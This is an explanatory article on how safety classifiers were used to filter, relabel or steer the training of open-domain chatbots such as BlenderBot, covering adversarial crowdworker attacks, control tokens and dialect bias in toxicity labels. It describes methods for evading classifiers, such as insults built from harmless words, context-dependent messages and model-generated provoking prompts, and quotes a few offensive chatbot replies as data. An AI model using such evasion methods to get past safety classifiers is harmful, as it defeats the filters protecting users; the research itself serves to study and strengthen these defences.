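# Safety classifiers as training signals for open-domain dialogue models

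## Chatbots trained on human conversation and the classifiers that screened them

An open-domain dialogue model is a language model trained to converse on any topic, with no fixed task such as booking a flight. Around 2020, the strongest of these models were trained on very large collections of online conversations between people, and they learned the insults in them too. Researchers responded with safety classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller models that label an utterance safe or unsafe. The obvious use of a safety classifier is to check a chatbot's reply before the user reads it. In 2020 and 2021, researchers also used the labels during training to determine which replies a chatbot would learn to give.

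### How BST 2.7B learned to converse

Many of the experiments started from BST 2.7B, the 2.7-billion-parameter version of Facebook's chatbot BlenderBot. Roller, Dinan and colleagues trained it in two stages, which they describe in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020).

For the first stage, pre-training, the team used 1.5 billion Reddit comments posted up to July 2019. The model received the thread leading up to a comment and learned to produce the comment. The team filtered the data with nine rules, which dropped comments such as those by known bots, those containing a web link, and those shorter than 5 characters or longer than 128 tokens (words or pieces of words). None of the rules concerned offensiveness, but one dropped comments marked as removed or deleted, which presumably excluded some abuse that moderators had already removed.

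The second stage, fine-tuning, used four much smaller sets of conversations that paid crowdworkers had written:

- ConvAI2 (140,000 utterances), in which two strangers with assigned personas get to know each other.
- Empathetic Dialogues (50,000), in which one person describes an emotional situation and the other listens.
- Wizard of Wikipedia (194,000), in which one speaker knows a good deal about the topic.
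- Blended Skill Talk (76,000), which mixes the three skills and gives BST its name.

The crowdworkers had explicit instructions not to use toxic or biased language. The model had already been trained on more than three thousand times as many Reddit comments as the 460,000 utterances they wrote, which were meant to make its replies more polite.

Both stages use maximum likelihood training. Write *x* for the conversation so far and *y* for the target reply, the reply in the training example that the model learns to reproduce. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimise

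$$\mathcal{L}(x,y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the *t*-th token of the target reply, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to it given the conversation and the earlier tokens of the reply. The loss falls whenever the model assigns a higher probability to what the human wrote, whether or not the reply is pleasant. If somebody on Reddit answered a question with a slur, minimising the loss makes the model more likely to use that slur in similar conversations.

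Roller and colleagues checked for this imitation with a small, 90-million-parameter version of the model. They took conversations from Reddit and from ConvAI2, had the model write the next reply, and ran a safety classifier over the results and over the replies that humans had really given. The classifier flagged these shares:

| Who wrote the reply | Reddit conversations | ConvAI2 conversations |
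|---|---|---|
| Humans | 18.5% | 3.8% |
| Model after pre-training only | 17.8% | 12.1% |
| Model after fine-tuning | 9.5% | 1.6% |

On Reddit threads, the pre-trained model was about as offensive as the Reddit users themselves. In the polite ConvAI2 chats, its replies were flagged three times as often as the humans' replies. Fine-tuning removed most of this excess but helped less on the Reddit threads, where the conversation was often rude before the model replied. The pattern was the same for the full-size model, which has 2.7 billion parameters. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) found that fine-tuning cut its flagged share on Reddit threads from 19.3% to 10.0%.

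Some of the remaining unsafe replies come from copying, since generative models of this type tend to echo the conversation so far. BST 2.7B also tends to agree with the user. Roller and colleagues therefore doubted that clean training data would be enough, because a user's unsafe messages could still draw unsafe replies.

Developers had good reason to expect that users would try to provoke chatbots into offensive replies. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot for 18-to-24-year-olds that learned from its exchanges with the public. Within 24 hours Tay was posting racist and Holocaust-denying tweets and Microsoft had switched it off. The BBC, in *Tay*, reported that Microsoft apologized and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people". BST 2.7B does not update its parameters during conversations, so users cannot retrain it as they did Tay, but they can still lead it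 to give offensive replies within a single conversation.

People also abuse chatbots without any coordinated attack. Xu and colleagues cite a 2015 comparison by Hill, Ford and Farreras that found almost 30 times as much profanity when people talked to the chatbot Cleverbot as when they talked to another person. Other studies they cite suggest that about one in ten human-bot conversations may contain unprovoked abuse of the bot.

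### Where a classifier can act

A safety classifier labels an utterance as safe or unsafe, sometimes taking the preceding turns into account. It learns from examples that people have labelled, some of which they wrote to fool earlier classifiers. In this work, "unsafe" mostly means offensive, which includes hate speech, personal attacks, profanity, and remarks that offend without containing any of these. Xu and colleagues did not study replies to users who express an intention to harm themselves, and they built a separate classifier for sensitive topics such as politics and medical advice.

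The same label can have quite different effects depending on where developers apply it. Xu and colleagues give the example of an exchange in which one person writes "I hate everyone. Acceptable?" and the other answers "I accept that I hate you too." Once a classifier has flagged this exchange, or something similar while the chatbot is in use, developers have five options.

1. They can remove the example, so that the model never trains on it. Xu and colleagues also tried removing whole authors, deleting everything by anyone for whom the classifier flagged more than 12% of posts.
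2. They can rewrite the target reply. The hostile message stays in the training data as input, but the answer becomes something harmless, for instance a non-sequitur: a stock reply that proposes a randomly chosen safe topic. The model then learns to change the subject. Xu and colleagues call this baked-in safety.
3. They can label the example with a control token. Both halves of the exchange stay as they were, and a marker added to the input states that the target reply is unsafe. Other examples carry a marker for safe. When the chatbot goes into use, developers set the marker to safe every time.
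4. They can filter candidates. The model generates several replies to a user, the classifier scores each one, and the system chooses among those that pass.
5. They can screen the final reply. The model generates one reply, and if the classifier flags it, a canned answer or a non-sequitur goes out instead. In the version that Xu and colleagues tested, the classifier checks the user's message too, and a flag on either side triggers the substitution. The substitute then enters the conversation history, so that the model can carry on from it. A classifier in this position is a safety layer, and Xu and colleagues call the pair a two-stage model.

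Removing, rewriting and labelling need the classifier only while the model trains. Filtering and screening need it running beside the chatbot for every message.

Blocking a list of banned words could in principle do several of these jobs with less compute, but it made little difference when Xu and colleagues tried it on BST 2.7B. A safety classifier flagged 9.1% of the model's replies to Reddit threads with the list and 10.0% without it, because the model still produced offensive sentences from inoffensive words.

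### The arguments for each placement

The best argument for a separate layer is that developers can put a better classifier in front of an existing chatbot the same day they train it, without changing the chatbot. Developers who used the classifier's labels to train the chatbot have to retrain it, which takes enough compute that Xu and colleagues ran many of their training comparisons on 400-million-parameter models instead of the full-sized one.

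Safety classifiers make mistakes. When one is used to filter a dialogue model's replies, it can spoil the conversation by flagging too many harmless remarks, or let offensive replies through. Training the model on the classifier's labels passes both kinds of error on to the model, where they are harder to correct.

*Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2021), the peer-reviewed version of the same work, lists three practical drawbacks of the layer. A chatbot with a layer is more complicated to share and deploy. It needs more computing power because two models have to be loaded. And when the developers publish the system openly, anyone who downloads it can remove the layer.

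The point about computing power is probably the weakest of the three. The larger of their classifiers had 622 million parameters according to the 2020 version of the work and 311 million according to the 2021 version, so it added between a ninth and a quarter to the size of BST 2.7B. The point about removal matters more for a laboratory that releases its models, as Facebook did with BlenderBot. Building safety in during training leaves no separate component to delete. Someone with the model's parameters and some skill could still fine-tune the safe behaviour away, but that takes more effort than skipping a step in the code.

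Xu and colleagues also argue that, in the longer term, safety should ideally be part of a single model that understands when what it is saying is unsafe. Adding a classifier layer doesn't require the chatbot to have this understanding, since it can produce the same offensive replies as before while the classifier catches them.

Whether training on a classifier's labels brings a model closer to that ideal depends on the training method. Removing offensive examples arguably moves it further away. A model trained without hostile messages does not learn how to respond to them, and if it tends to copy its input, it may repeat the hostility. Xu and colleagues cite Gehman and colleagues (2020), who found that training on sanitised text reduced the toxic content a language model produced unprompted but left it vulnerable to particular prompts. If developers filter only the fine-tuning sets, which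 are mostly clean already, the model can still use offensive language it learned in pre-training. Rewriting the target replies is meant to teach the model how to respond to hostile messages, because these stay in the data with suitable replies. Control tokens keep the offensive replies as well, and rely on the model learning to distinguish them from inoffensive ones.

### How the experiments measure safety and conversation

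A chatbot that answers every message with "I don't know how to respond" will rarely offend anyone, but almost nobody will want to talk to it. The experiments therefore measure safety and conversation quality separately.

The easiest safety measure to compute is the classifier firing rate, the share of a model's replies that a safety classifier flags. Xu and colleagues computed it on replies to 2,000 Reddit conversations and 2,000 ConvAI2 conversations, and ran a word list over the same replies. The word list can be very misleading. It flagged 0.1% of the Reddit replies from DialoGPT, a rival chatbot, while the classifier flagged 21.4%. The firing rate, however, can't fairly judge a two-stage model, in which a classifier screens the chatbot's replies. If the same classifier is used for screening and measurement, the system automatically gets a perfect score, and if different ones are used,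 the score mostly reflects how much the two classifiers agree.

The main comparisons use human judgement. The OK rate is the share of a model's replies that human judges call safe on a fixed set of test conversations. Xu and colleagues used 180 conversations in which crowdworkers had tried to make various chatbots say something unsafe. Each model writes the next reply, and three people judge it. The 2021 version adds 180 messages from a collection of toxic Wikipedia comments, which were not written with chatbots in mind.

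The sets are small, so small gaps between models mean little. Treating the 180 replies as a random sample gives an OK rate near 55% a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way. On the adversarial conversations, BST 2.7B scored 55.0% and the version with only pre-training scored 57.2%, a difference of four replies. By this measure, fine-tuning on polite conversation had not helped, although it had halved the firing rate on Reddit threads.

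The term F1 appears in this literature with two unrelated meanings. In both, it combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Unsafe F1 grades a classifier. Precision is the share of flagged utterances that really are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe utterances that the classifier flags. The formula punishes a classifier that does well on only one of the two. When Xu and colleagues ran a safety classifier on conversations about sensitive topics, and counted every one of them as something to catch, precision was 100% but recall was 9.61%, and F1 came to only 17.5%. (The same figures show how little "offensive" overlaps with "sensitive".)

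Reply F1 measures the word overlap between a chatbot's reply and the one a human gave at the same point in the conversation. It does not measure safety. Even good models score low, because there are many reasonable ways to reply to most messages. BST 2.7B scored 0.182 on ConvAI2, up from 0.127 before fine-tuning.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the human reply, token by token. It is the exponential of the average loss per token, $\exp(\mathcal{L}/N)$ for a text of *N* tokens, and lower is better. Fine-tuning reduced the perplexity of BST 2.7B on ConvAI2 from 15.70 to 8.74, so the fine-tuned model was about as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing evenly among nine tokens. Perplexities are comparable only between models that divide text into tokens in the same way. Even then, lower perplexity does not guarantee better conversation. The 9.4-billion-parameter BlenderBot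 had lower perplexity than BST 2.7B, but people preferred the smaller model in 56% of direct comparisons.

Those direct comparisons follow the ACUTE-Eval procedure, which Li, Weston and Roller introduced in *ACUTE-EVAL* (2019) to replace numerical ratings, because people can give different scores to the same quality. A judge sees two complete conversations side by side, each between a chatbot and a human, and picks one of the chatbots. For engagingness, the question is "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" Li and colleagues chose this wording over two alternatives because judges agreed on it most often, 87.5% of the time on a test pair with a clear winner. They discard the answers of any judge who fails a control comparison between a human and a weak chatbot, then use a binomial test to check whether the split between the two models could plausibly be due to chance.

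In this test, judges preferred BST 2.7B to Google's chatbot Meena 75% to 25%, and split 49% to 51% between its conversations and conversations between humans. Roller and colleagues warned against taking the second result at face value because the chats were short, began with "Hi!" and rarely got past small talk.

When Xu and colleagues compared their safer models with BST 2.7B, they hoped to find no significant difference in engagingness, because they wanted models that were safer but equally engaging. A small sample can easily produce that result even when the models differ. In one of the comparisons by Roller and colleagues, with about 140 trials, a split of 57% to 43% was not significant, so a safety method could reduce a chatbot's appeal by a fair amount without the test detecting it.

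## Build It, Break It, Fix It and the classifiers that supplied the labels

A chatbot that learns from a classifier's labels also learns from the classifier's mistakes, so the source of the labels matters. Xu and colleagues used classifiers that grew out of an earlier project at Facebook. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) tried to train a classifier that would still work when people deliberately looked for insults it would miss.

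Dinan and colleagues started with Wikipedia Toxic Comments, about 150,000 comments from the Talk pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss changes to articles. The Wikimedia Foundation and Jigsaw, a unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, had collected the comments to identify personal attacks. The labels cover six kinds of toxicity, including threats, insults and "identity hate". They merged the six into a single offensive class, which makes up about a tenth of the comments.

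"Build It, Break It, Fix It" reports an unsafe F1 of about 83 for BERT, a widely used pre-trained language model, fine-tuned on this data. A much simpler classifier, which averages the vectors of the words in a comment, reached 71. Their scores are much closer (96.7 against 94.8) when F1 is averaged over both classes in proportion to their size, because nine in ten comments are harmless and almost any classifier does well on those.

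### How the loop works

The project needed a definition of "offensive" that crowdworkers could apply to a chat, because arguments between Wikipedia editors are not much like small talk. Dinan and colleagues told the workers to treat a message as offensive unless it was "ok to send in a friendly conversation with someone you just met online". They chose this wording to avoid imposing their own definition, so the standard depends on each worker's sense of what strangers find acceptable.

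The procedure has four steps:

1. Build it: train a classifier on the Wikipedia comments.
2. Break it: ask crowdworkers to write messages that they consider offensive but that the classifier marks as safe. A worker can earn up to five points, with two tries for each, and learns the classifier's verdict after every try. The points have no cash value.
3. Fix it: retrain the classifier on the successful attacks together with the earlier data.
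4. Repeat with the retrained classifier. From the second round on, a message succeeds only if it gets past both the original classifier and the latest one.

Dinan and colleagues ran three rounds and collected 1,000 successful attacks in each. For comparison, they asked workers for another 3,000 offensive messages without giving them a classifier to beat. They mixed both sets with nine times as many safe utterances. These came from the polite ConvAI2 chats, and two workers checked each one.

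In the first round, workers earned an average of 4.56 points out of 5, so the Wikipedia classifier gave almost no protection against someone trying to get past it. The average fell to 2.56 in the second round and 1.6 in the third. The rule about beating two classifiers contributed little to this fall, since fewer than 1% of the messages workers submitted got past the newer classifier but not the original one.

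The attacks also contained fewer obscenities. About 18% of the ordinary offensive messages contained a word from a list of obscenities, compared with 2.6% of first-round attacks and 1.2% of third-round attacks. Workers instead used negation, figures of speech such as "snakes hiding in the grass", and insults that require some knowledge of the world, such as knowing that many cultures find eating cats offensive.

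The table gives the unsafe F1 of three classifiers on three test sets.

| Training data | Wikipedia comments | Ordinary offensive messages | Adversarial messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia only | 83.3 | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| Wikipedia and ordinary messages | 82.1 | 88.0 | 41.8 |
| Wikipedia and adversarial messages | 78.0 | 83.7 | 67.6 |

The Wikipedia classifier scored zero by design, because every adversarial message had to get past it to enter the set. Comparing the other two classifiers is more informative. Each trained on 3,000 new offensive messages, less those held back for testing. The one trained on ordinary messages scored only 13.7 on the third-round attacks, while the one trained on adversarial messages scored 59.9. Some of this advantage comes from training and testing on messages that workers wrote under the same instructions. The better classifier still missed half of the third-round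 attacks.

The training that made the classifier more robust also made it flag more harmless text. On the Wikipedia comments, adversarial training raised recall from 81.5% to 86.1% but lowered precision from 85.3% to 71.4%. About 29% of the comments that the retrained classifier flagged were harmless, roughly twice the share before. This isn't very surprising, since the attacks were insults made out of harmless words, and a classifier trained to flag them will flag more harmless text too. Somebody who only wants to block abuse may accept the extra false positives, but they are less acceptable when labelling a chatbot's training data.

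In a final round, workers saw part of a ConvAI2 conversation and had to continue it offensively. Their average score rose back to 2.89, although they faced the best classifier from the earlier rounds. That classifier judged each message in isolation, and workers could now write messages that were offensive only in reply to earlier ones. Dinan and colleagues then trained new classifiers on these conversations. Unsafe F1 averaged 59.0 when the classifier received only the last message and 66.4 when it also received the preceding turns. Without a marker showing which part of the input was the message to classify, context added 3.7 points instead of 7.4 and made the simple word-averaging classifier considerably worse.

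### The improved classifiers

Xu and colleagues used both the data and the trained classifiers that Dinan and colleagues had released. They kept the general design but replaced BERT with models they had pre-trained on Reddit comments by hiding some of the words in each and training the model to fill them in. They then fine-tuned these models on the Wikipedia comments and on the ordinary and adversarial messages.

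They trained models of two sizes, but their two papers report different parameter counts. The 2020 preprint gives 256 million and 622 million, while the 2021 conference paper gives 128 million and 311 million. The scores are identical in both papers and the later counts are exactly half the earlier ones, so these are probably the same models and one paper's counts are wrong.

| Classifier | Wikipedia comments | Ordinary offensive messages | Adversarial messages |
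|---|---|---|---|
| Dinan and colleagues, adversarially trained | 78.0 | 83.7 | 67.6 |
| Xu and colleagues, smaller | 85.0 | 90.7 | 80.4 |
| Xu and colleagues, larger | 84.8 | 95.1 | 85.9 |
| Xu and colleagues, larger, semi-supervised | 83.1 | 94.8 | 80.0 |

Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the Reddit pre-training, which seems plausible for a classifier of informal chat. However, the gain on the adversarial messages may slightly overstate the new classifiers' advantage. Those messages entered the test set because BERT-based classifiers had missed them, so another BERT-based classifier is likely to make some of the same mistakes, while a model with different pre-training is less likely to.

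To get more training data without paying people to label it, Xu and colleagues also trained a semi-supervised version. They had their best classifier so far label Reddit comments and the Blended Skill Talk conversations, then trained a new classifier on these labels together with the human ones. It did no better on any of the three tests than the larger classifier trained without the extra data, and it scored almost six points lower on the adversarial messages. A likely reason is that the added labels contain no new information about the cases the first classifier got wrong. When it labeled an insult as harmless, the new classifier learned from that label as if it were correct.

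All three classifiers scored only about 61 on conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot, so Xu and colleagues trained another on such attacks.

### Why label errors matter more in training

Using a classifier to label a chatbot's training data resembles the semi-supervised experiment on a much larger scale. Xu and colleagues removed every Reddit example in which the classifier flagged either the message or the reply, which cut the pre-training set of 1.5 billion examples by 30%, or about 450 million. That is too many to check by hand, and if one in ten was flagged wrongly, the filter removed 45 million harmless exchanges.

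A safety layer makes errors too, but developers can look through the messages it flags, notice a pattern, and adjust the threshold or swap the classifier. Errors the chatbot learned in training remain until developers relabel the data and retrain it.

It also makes a difference whether the errors are random or systematic. If the classifier wrongly flags one harmless reply in twenty with no pattern to it, the model still has many similar replies to learn from, and the damage is probably small. If the errors fall mostly on one group's way of speaking, the model learns the pattern. What it learns depends on the method:

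- Removing flagged examples leaves the model with less practice in understanding and answering people who speak that way.
- Replacing flagged replies with non-sequiturs trains the model to change the subject when such a person talks to it.
- With control tokens, that way of speaking turns up more often among the examples marked unsafe, so setting the marker to safe steers the chatbot away from it.

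Removing whole authors would be especially harsh. Xu and colleagues set the cut-off at 12% of an author's posts, which left only 30% of the data. A person who never wrote anything offensive would lose every post if the classifier mislabeled one in eight as offensive.

Automatic evaluation might not reveal the problem. Xu and colleagues measured how often a classifier from the earlier project fired, and that classifier shared much of its training data with the ones that supplied their labels. If both had the same bias against a dialect, a chatbot that had learned to avoid the dialect would look safer.

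### Dialect bias in the labels

There is good evidence of this kind of bias against African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans use. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two sets of tweets that researchers often use to train toxicity classifiers, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary and compared the estimate with crowdworkers' labels. African American English had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller set and 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one.

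They then trained a classifier on each set. Of the tweets that human annotators had not labelled offensive, the classifier trained on the smaller set wrongly gave that label to 46.3% of those in African American English and 9.0% of those in the English typical of white users. Overall accuracy did not reveal this difference, and was higher for African American English (94.3% against 87.5%). Annotators labelled most tweets in this set offensive, so a classifier that uses the label too readily still agrees with them most of the time.

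Sap and colleagues saw the same thing outside Twitter when they tried sentences on Perspective, a toxicity detector from Jigsaw. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%, although speakers of African American English understand the second sentence as harmless.

Estimating dialect from text is a weak point in this research. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) calls the practice contested and warns that a dialect detector trained on Twitter may have learned the same stereotypes as the toxicity classifiers. Sap and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the test on tweets from people who had reported their own race. Their classifiers were 1.5 times as likely to label tweets by African American authors offensive. As they acknowledge, that comparison still assumes that the two groups' tweets are equally inoffensive on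 average. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found bias in the same direction in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

Part of the bias comes from the annotators. Sap and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether 1,351 tweets could offend anyone. For tweets in African American English, 42.5% of the answers were "yes" when workers saw only the text, and 33.1% when they were also told the likely dialect. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) examined annotators' beliefs, and in one of its studies 173 annotators rated about 600 posts. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic, according to the summary in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026).

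Better training can reduce the problem. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier to detect toxic text while suppressing features associated with African American English. They report substantially fewer false positives on text in that dialect, with little loss in detection performance.

None of these studies tested the classifiers of Dinan and colleagues or Xu and colleagues, which were trained on Wikipedia comments and crowdworkers' messages instead of tweets, but there is reason to expect a similar bias in them. Their safe conversation examples came from polite small talk between crowdworkers, which probably contains little dialect of any kind. Xu and colleagues employed only English speakers in the United States as annotators and used the majority's label. In their 2021 paper, they cite Sap and colleagues and call for work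 on how classifiers trained on these datasets may be biased against demographic groups.

More recent tests suggest that the bias persists. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran a widely used classifier called toxic-bert on text in both dialects. On average, it scored African American English 1.8 times as high for toxicity and 8.8 times as high for "identity hate". That category also appears in the Wikipedia Toxic Comments labels, so toxic-bert may well be more similar to the chatbot classifiers than the Twitter models are. However, it is only one model, and a ratio of average scores does not measure how many harmless messages it would flag.

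*Policy Over Purpose* (2026) audited general-purpose language models and models built for moderation on a harder problem, slurs that members of the targeted group have reclaimed for use among themselves. The models' agreement with human judgement was close to chance and often below it, and their errors fell disproportionately on Black users. The moderation models were not consistently better than the general-purpose ones. The best general-purpose model tested was GPT-4o, from 2024, so newer models may do better.

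## Control tokens for safety and style

Control tokens add a classifier's labels to a chatbot's training data without removing or rewriting any replies. Researchers used such tokens to make chatbots less repetitive before Xu and colleagues tried them for safety.

### How the tokens work

The classifier labels each target reply, and the developers add the matching token, Safe or Unsafe, to the end of the input, after the conversation so far. The model then trains as usual. When the model is in use, the developers always add the Safe token.

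Take the exchange in which one person writes "I hate everyone. Acceptable?" The training input is this message followed by the Unsafe token, and the target reply is still "I accept that I hate you too." With *c* for the token, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x,c,y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t})$$

The only change from the ordinary loss is the *c*. The model still learns to produce the hateful reply, but it should learn to produce it mainly when the Unsafe token is present.

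If the model learned this perfectly, its replies with the Safe token would follow from the definition of conditional probability. For any reply *y* that the classifier labels safe,

$$p(y \mid x, \text{safe}) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(\text{safe} \mid x)}$$

and every other reply would have probability zero. If people answer a message in ten equally common ways and the classifier flags four of them, the model would choose evenly among the other six. A perfect Safe token would therefore have the same effect as generating replies and discarding the flagged ones, without the cost of running a classifier. It would also let through every offensive reply that the classifier misses.

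The classifier is likely to miss replies that are offensive only in context. It labels the target reply, and the classifiers Xu and colleagues had inherited or improved were trained on single messages. In another of their training examples, someone calls a man ugly and he replies, "So are you!" The reply isn't offensive by itself, so it could easily get the Safe token.

Style tokens work in the same way. Researchers at Facebook had previously produced dialogue in 215 styles, from calm and cheerful to hostile and cruel, and trained a classifier to recognise them. Xu and colleagues labelled training replies with their styles, and could then use the "calm" token to steer the model's replies. They did not need to define offensiveness, because they expected calm replies to be less offensive.

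### Effects on ordinary replies

Xu and colleagues trained 400-million-parameter models from scratch on Reddit comments with control tokens, then used a safety classifier and a word list to check the models' replies to Reddit conversations.

| Token in use | Flagged by the classifier | Flagged by the word list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 4.2% |
| Safe | 6.1% | 0.9% |
| Calm | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| Cheerful | 4.9% | 1.6% |
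| Relaxed | 13.0% | 9.3% |
| Unsafe | 74.4% | 22.8% |
| Angry | 65.7% | 55.8% |
| Hostile | 81.4% | 39.1% |
| Cruel | 85.9% | 37.2% |

The models clearly learned to use the tokens. The Safe token reduced the flagged share by more than 60%, about as much as removing every flagged example from the training data, which left a model of the same size with a flagged share of 5.8%.

Surprisingly, "calm" did better than the Safe token, which was made for the purpose. With 2,000 replies per token, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps the Safe token covers everything the classifier doesn't flag, including many irritable or sarcastic replies, while "calm" selects a narrower range. The result for "relaxed" is a good reason not to choose a style by its name. Xu and colleagues had classed it as positive, but it more than doubled the share of replies containing a listed word, perhaps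 because people on Reddit swear when they are relaxed.

Adding the Safe token by fine-tuning BST 2.7B had a much smaller effect. The classifier flagged 8.0% of the replies to Reddit conversations, down from 10.0%. On the polite ConvAI2 conversations, the share fell from 1.8% to 0.5%, and word overlap with human replies did not fall (reply F1 was 0.185, against 0.182 before).

The result on Reddit was probably weak because the fine-tuning data contained few unsafe replies, which gave the model little from which to learn the token's effect. If Xu and colleagues fine-tuned on the crowdworkers' conversations, as they did for style control, almost every example carried the Safe token. The classifier flags only about 4% of the human replies in ConvAI2.

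Their experiment with gendered words is consistent with this explanation. To reduce gender bias, they followed a 2019 method that some of the same researchers had developed. They used a word list to sort the target replies into four groups, by whether they contained female words, male words, both or neither. They gave each example its group's token, and always supplied the "neither" token when using the model. These groups are much closer in size than safe and unsafe replies are in polite conversation, so the tokens carry more information.

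After fine-tuning on these tokens, BST 2.7B used male words in 4.4% of its replies to Reddit conversations, down from 10.4%, and female words in 1.5%, down from 2.7%. The share of replies that the safety classifier flagged fell to 5.3%, a larger reduction than the safety token achieved. Simply preventing the model from using gendered words had much less effect, with 9.4% of replies flagged, so the gender token seems to have changed what the replies were about. Replies that mention no men or women presumably contain fewer remarks about people, and so fewer insults.

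Part of the fall may come from the classifier. Toxicity classifiers tend to overestimate the toxicity of text that mentions minority identities, and a classifier that scored text as more toxic for containing the word "woman" would rate a model safer for avoiding it. The token raised perplexity from 8.8 to 9.7, but human judges split evenly on whether they would rather talk to this model or the original.

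### The tokens under provocation

The improvement disappeared when Xu and colleagues had human judges rate replies in conversations where crowdworkers had tried to make chatbots say something unsafe. The 400-million-parameter model had an OK rate of 60.0% with "calm" and 62.2% without control, a difference of four replies out of 180. "Calm" may have had no effect, but an improvement as large as in the Reddit results would have been visible. With "hostile", the OK rate was 21.1%. The gender-controlled model scored 55.6%, one reply better than BST 2.7B at 55.0%. Xu and colleagues argue that this is the wrong test for a method meant to reduce gender bias, and recommend the method anyway because it did not make the chatbot less engaging.

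Xu and colleagues left the Safe token out of both this test and the comparisons of engagingness. They chose the style tokens for human judgement because the automatic results for those tokens looked promising. Their only evidence for the Safe token comes from automatic measures on conversations that were not designed to provoke a chatbot. They call their results on control "inconclusive", which seems fair for the method as a whole, although the result for "calm" is discouraging.

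The result for "hostile" helps narrow down why "calm" failed. The "hostile" token changed the model's replies drastically, so the model was not ignoring its token when the user was provocative. In one test conversation, the user asked how the chatbot felt about "the lesser competent folk". With "calm", the model answered that it had no opinion and just enjoyed watching the game. With "hostile", it swore at the user. However, a hostile token and a provocative user both push the model towards an offensive reply, while "calm" has to counteract the user's influence.

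"Calm" or Safe might lose that contest for at least two reasons. First, a calm reply can still be offensive. When a user in the test set wrote that women belong in the home, BST 2.7B answered "They sure do" and went on pleasantly about its retirement. The tone is already calm, and a classifier given only the reply would not flag it. Better training on the same labels would not prevent this kind of agreement, since even the perfect Safe token described above would allow it.

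A second problem is that the user's message also predicts the reply. In Reddit threads, hostile messages tend to get hostile answers, so the training data often paired hostile input with the Unsafe token. A hostile message may therefore have some of the effect of an Unsafe token, and pairing it with the developers' Safe token creates a combination that was rarer in training. These models also tend to copy their input, which makes the problem worse.

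### Control tokens against training on clean text

Another comparison was also unfavourable to control tokens. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) collected 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half, and had language models continue the first half 25 times, using up to 20 tokens each time. They scored the continuations with Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity detector. The table gives the probability that at least one of the 25 was toxic, for OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and three attempts to improve it.

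| Model | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| With a control token | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| With a list of banned words | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| After further training on non-toxic text | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

The control token did about as well as banning swear words. Further training on non-toxic text did far better, but toxic prompts were still more likely than not to lead to a toxic continuation.

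The comparison is uneven because the two methods used different training sets of about 150,000 documents each. The non-toxic set came from the least toxic 2% of the corpus, while the control-token set was a random sample. Only about 2.1% of the corpus counts as toxic, so the random sample probably contained around 3,000 toxic documents, and nearly all the rest carried the same non-toxic token. Much as in the fine-tuning of BST 2.7B, the model had few examples of what the token was meant to exclude, and it had already completed its main training before the tokens were introduced.

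Gehman and colleagues also tested CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained from the start with a token marking each document's source. When they set the token to Wikipedia and gave no prompt, CTRL was markedly less toxic than the other models. With prompts, most of this advantage disappeared. The probability of a toxic continuation was 0.82 for toxic prompts and 0.44 for non-toxic ones, compared with 0.85 and 0.50 when the token was set to general web text.

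### Training with tokens from the start

The best results for control tokens came three years later. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens of text. They scored every sentence for toxicity with the Detoxify classifier and put a Good or Bad token in front of each sentence based on its score. At generation time, they started the text with Good and blocked the model from generating Bad.

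Unlike the earlier designs, this one showed the model the tokens throughout training. It also labelled single sentences, which worked substantially better than labelling whole documents. The cutoff between Good and Bad seems to have been strict. The paper lists it as 0.00056, and if this is a probability of toxicity, many sentences that no reader would object to would have received the Bad token. Both tokens would then be common, giving the model plenty of examples of each to learn from.

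Korbak and colleagues generated 4,096 texts from each model without a prompt. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after training with control tokens, and the second score was still falling when training ended. The model trained with control tokens was slightly better than the ordinary one at predicting the last word of a passage. Filtering out toxic documents also reduced toxicity a good deal, but lowered accuracy on that task.

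These scores somewhat overstate how well the method works, because Detoxify both labelled the training data and scored the results. A model that had learned Detoxify's mistakes would score better than it should. No human judged the texts for offensiveness.

In the experiment, another language model, OpenAI's InstructGPT, wrote prompts meant to provoke offensive text. The attack ran for ten rounds, and the prompts that worked best in each round were the most likely to serve as examples for the next. Against these prompts, the models with control tokens remained up to ten times less toxic than the ordinary ones, but their toxicity kept rising from round to round, with no clear sign of levelling off. A method that directly lowers the probability of the words in bad sentences was by far the most robust on toxicity, but it badly damaged the model's ability to predict text.

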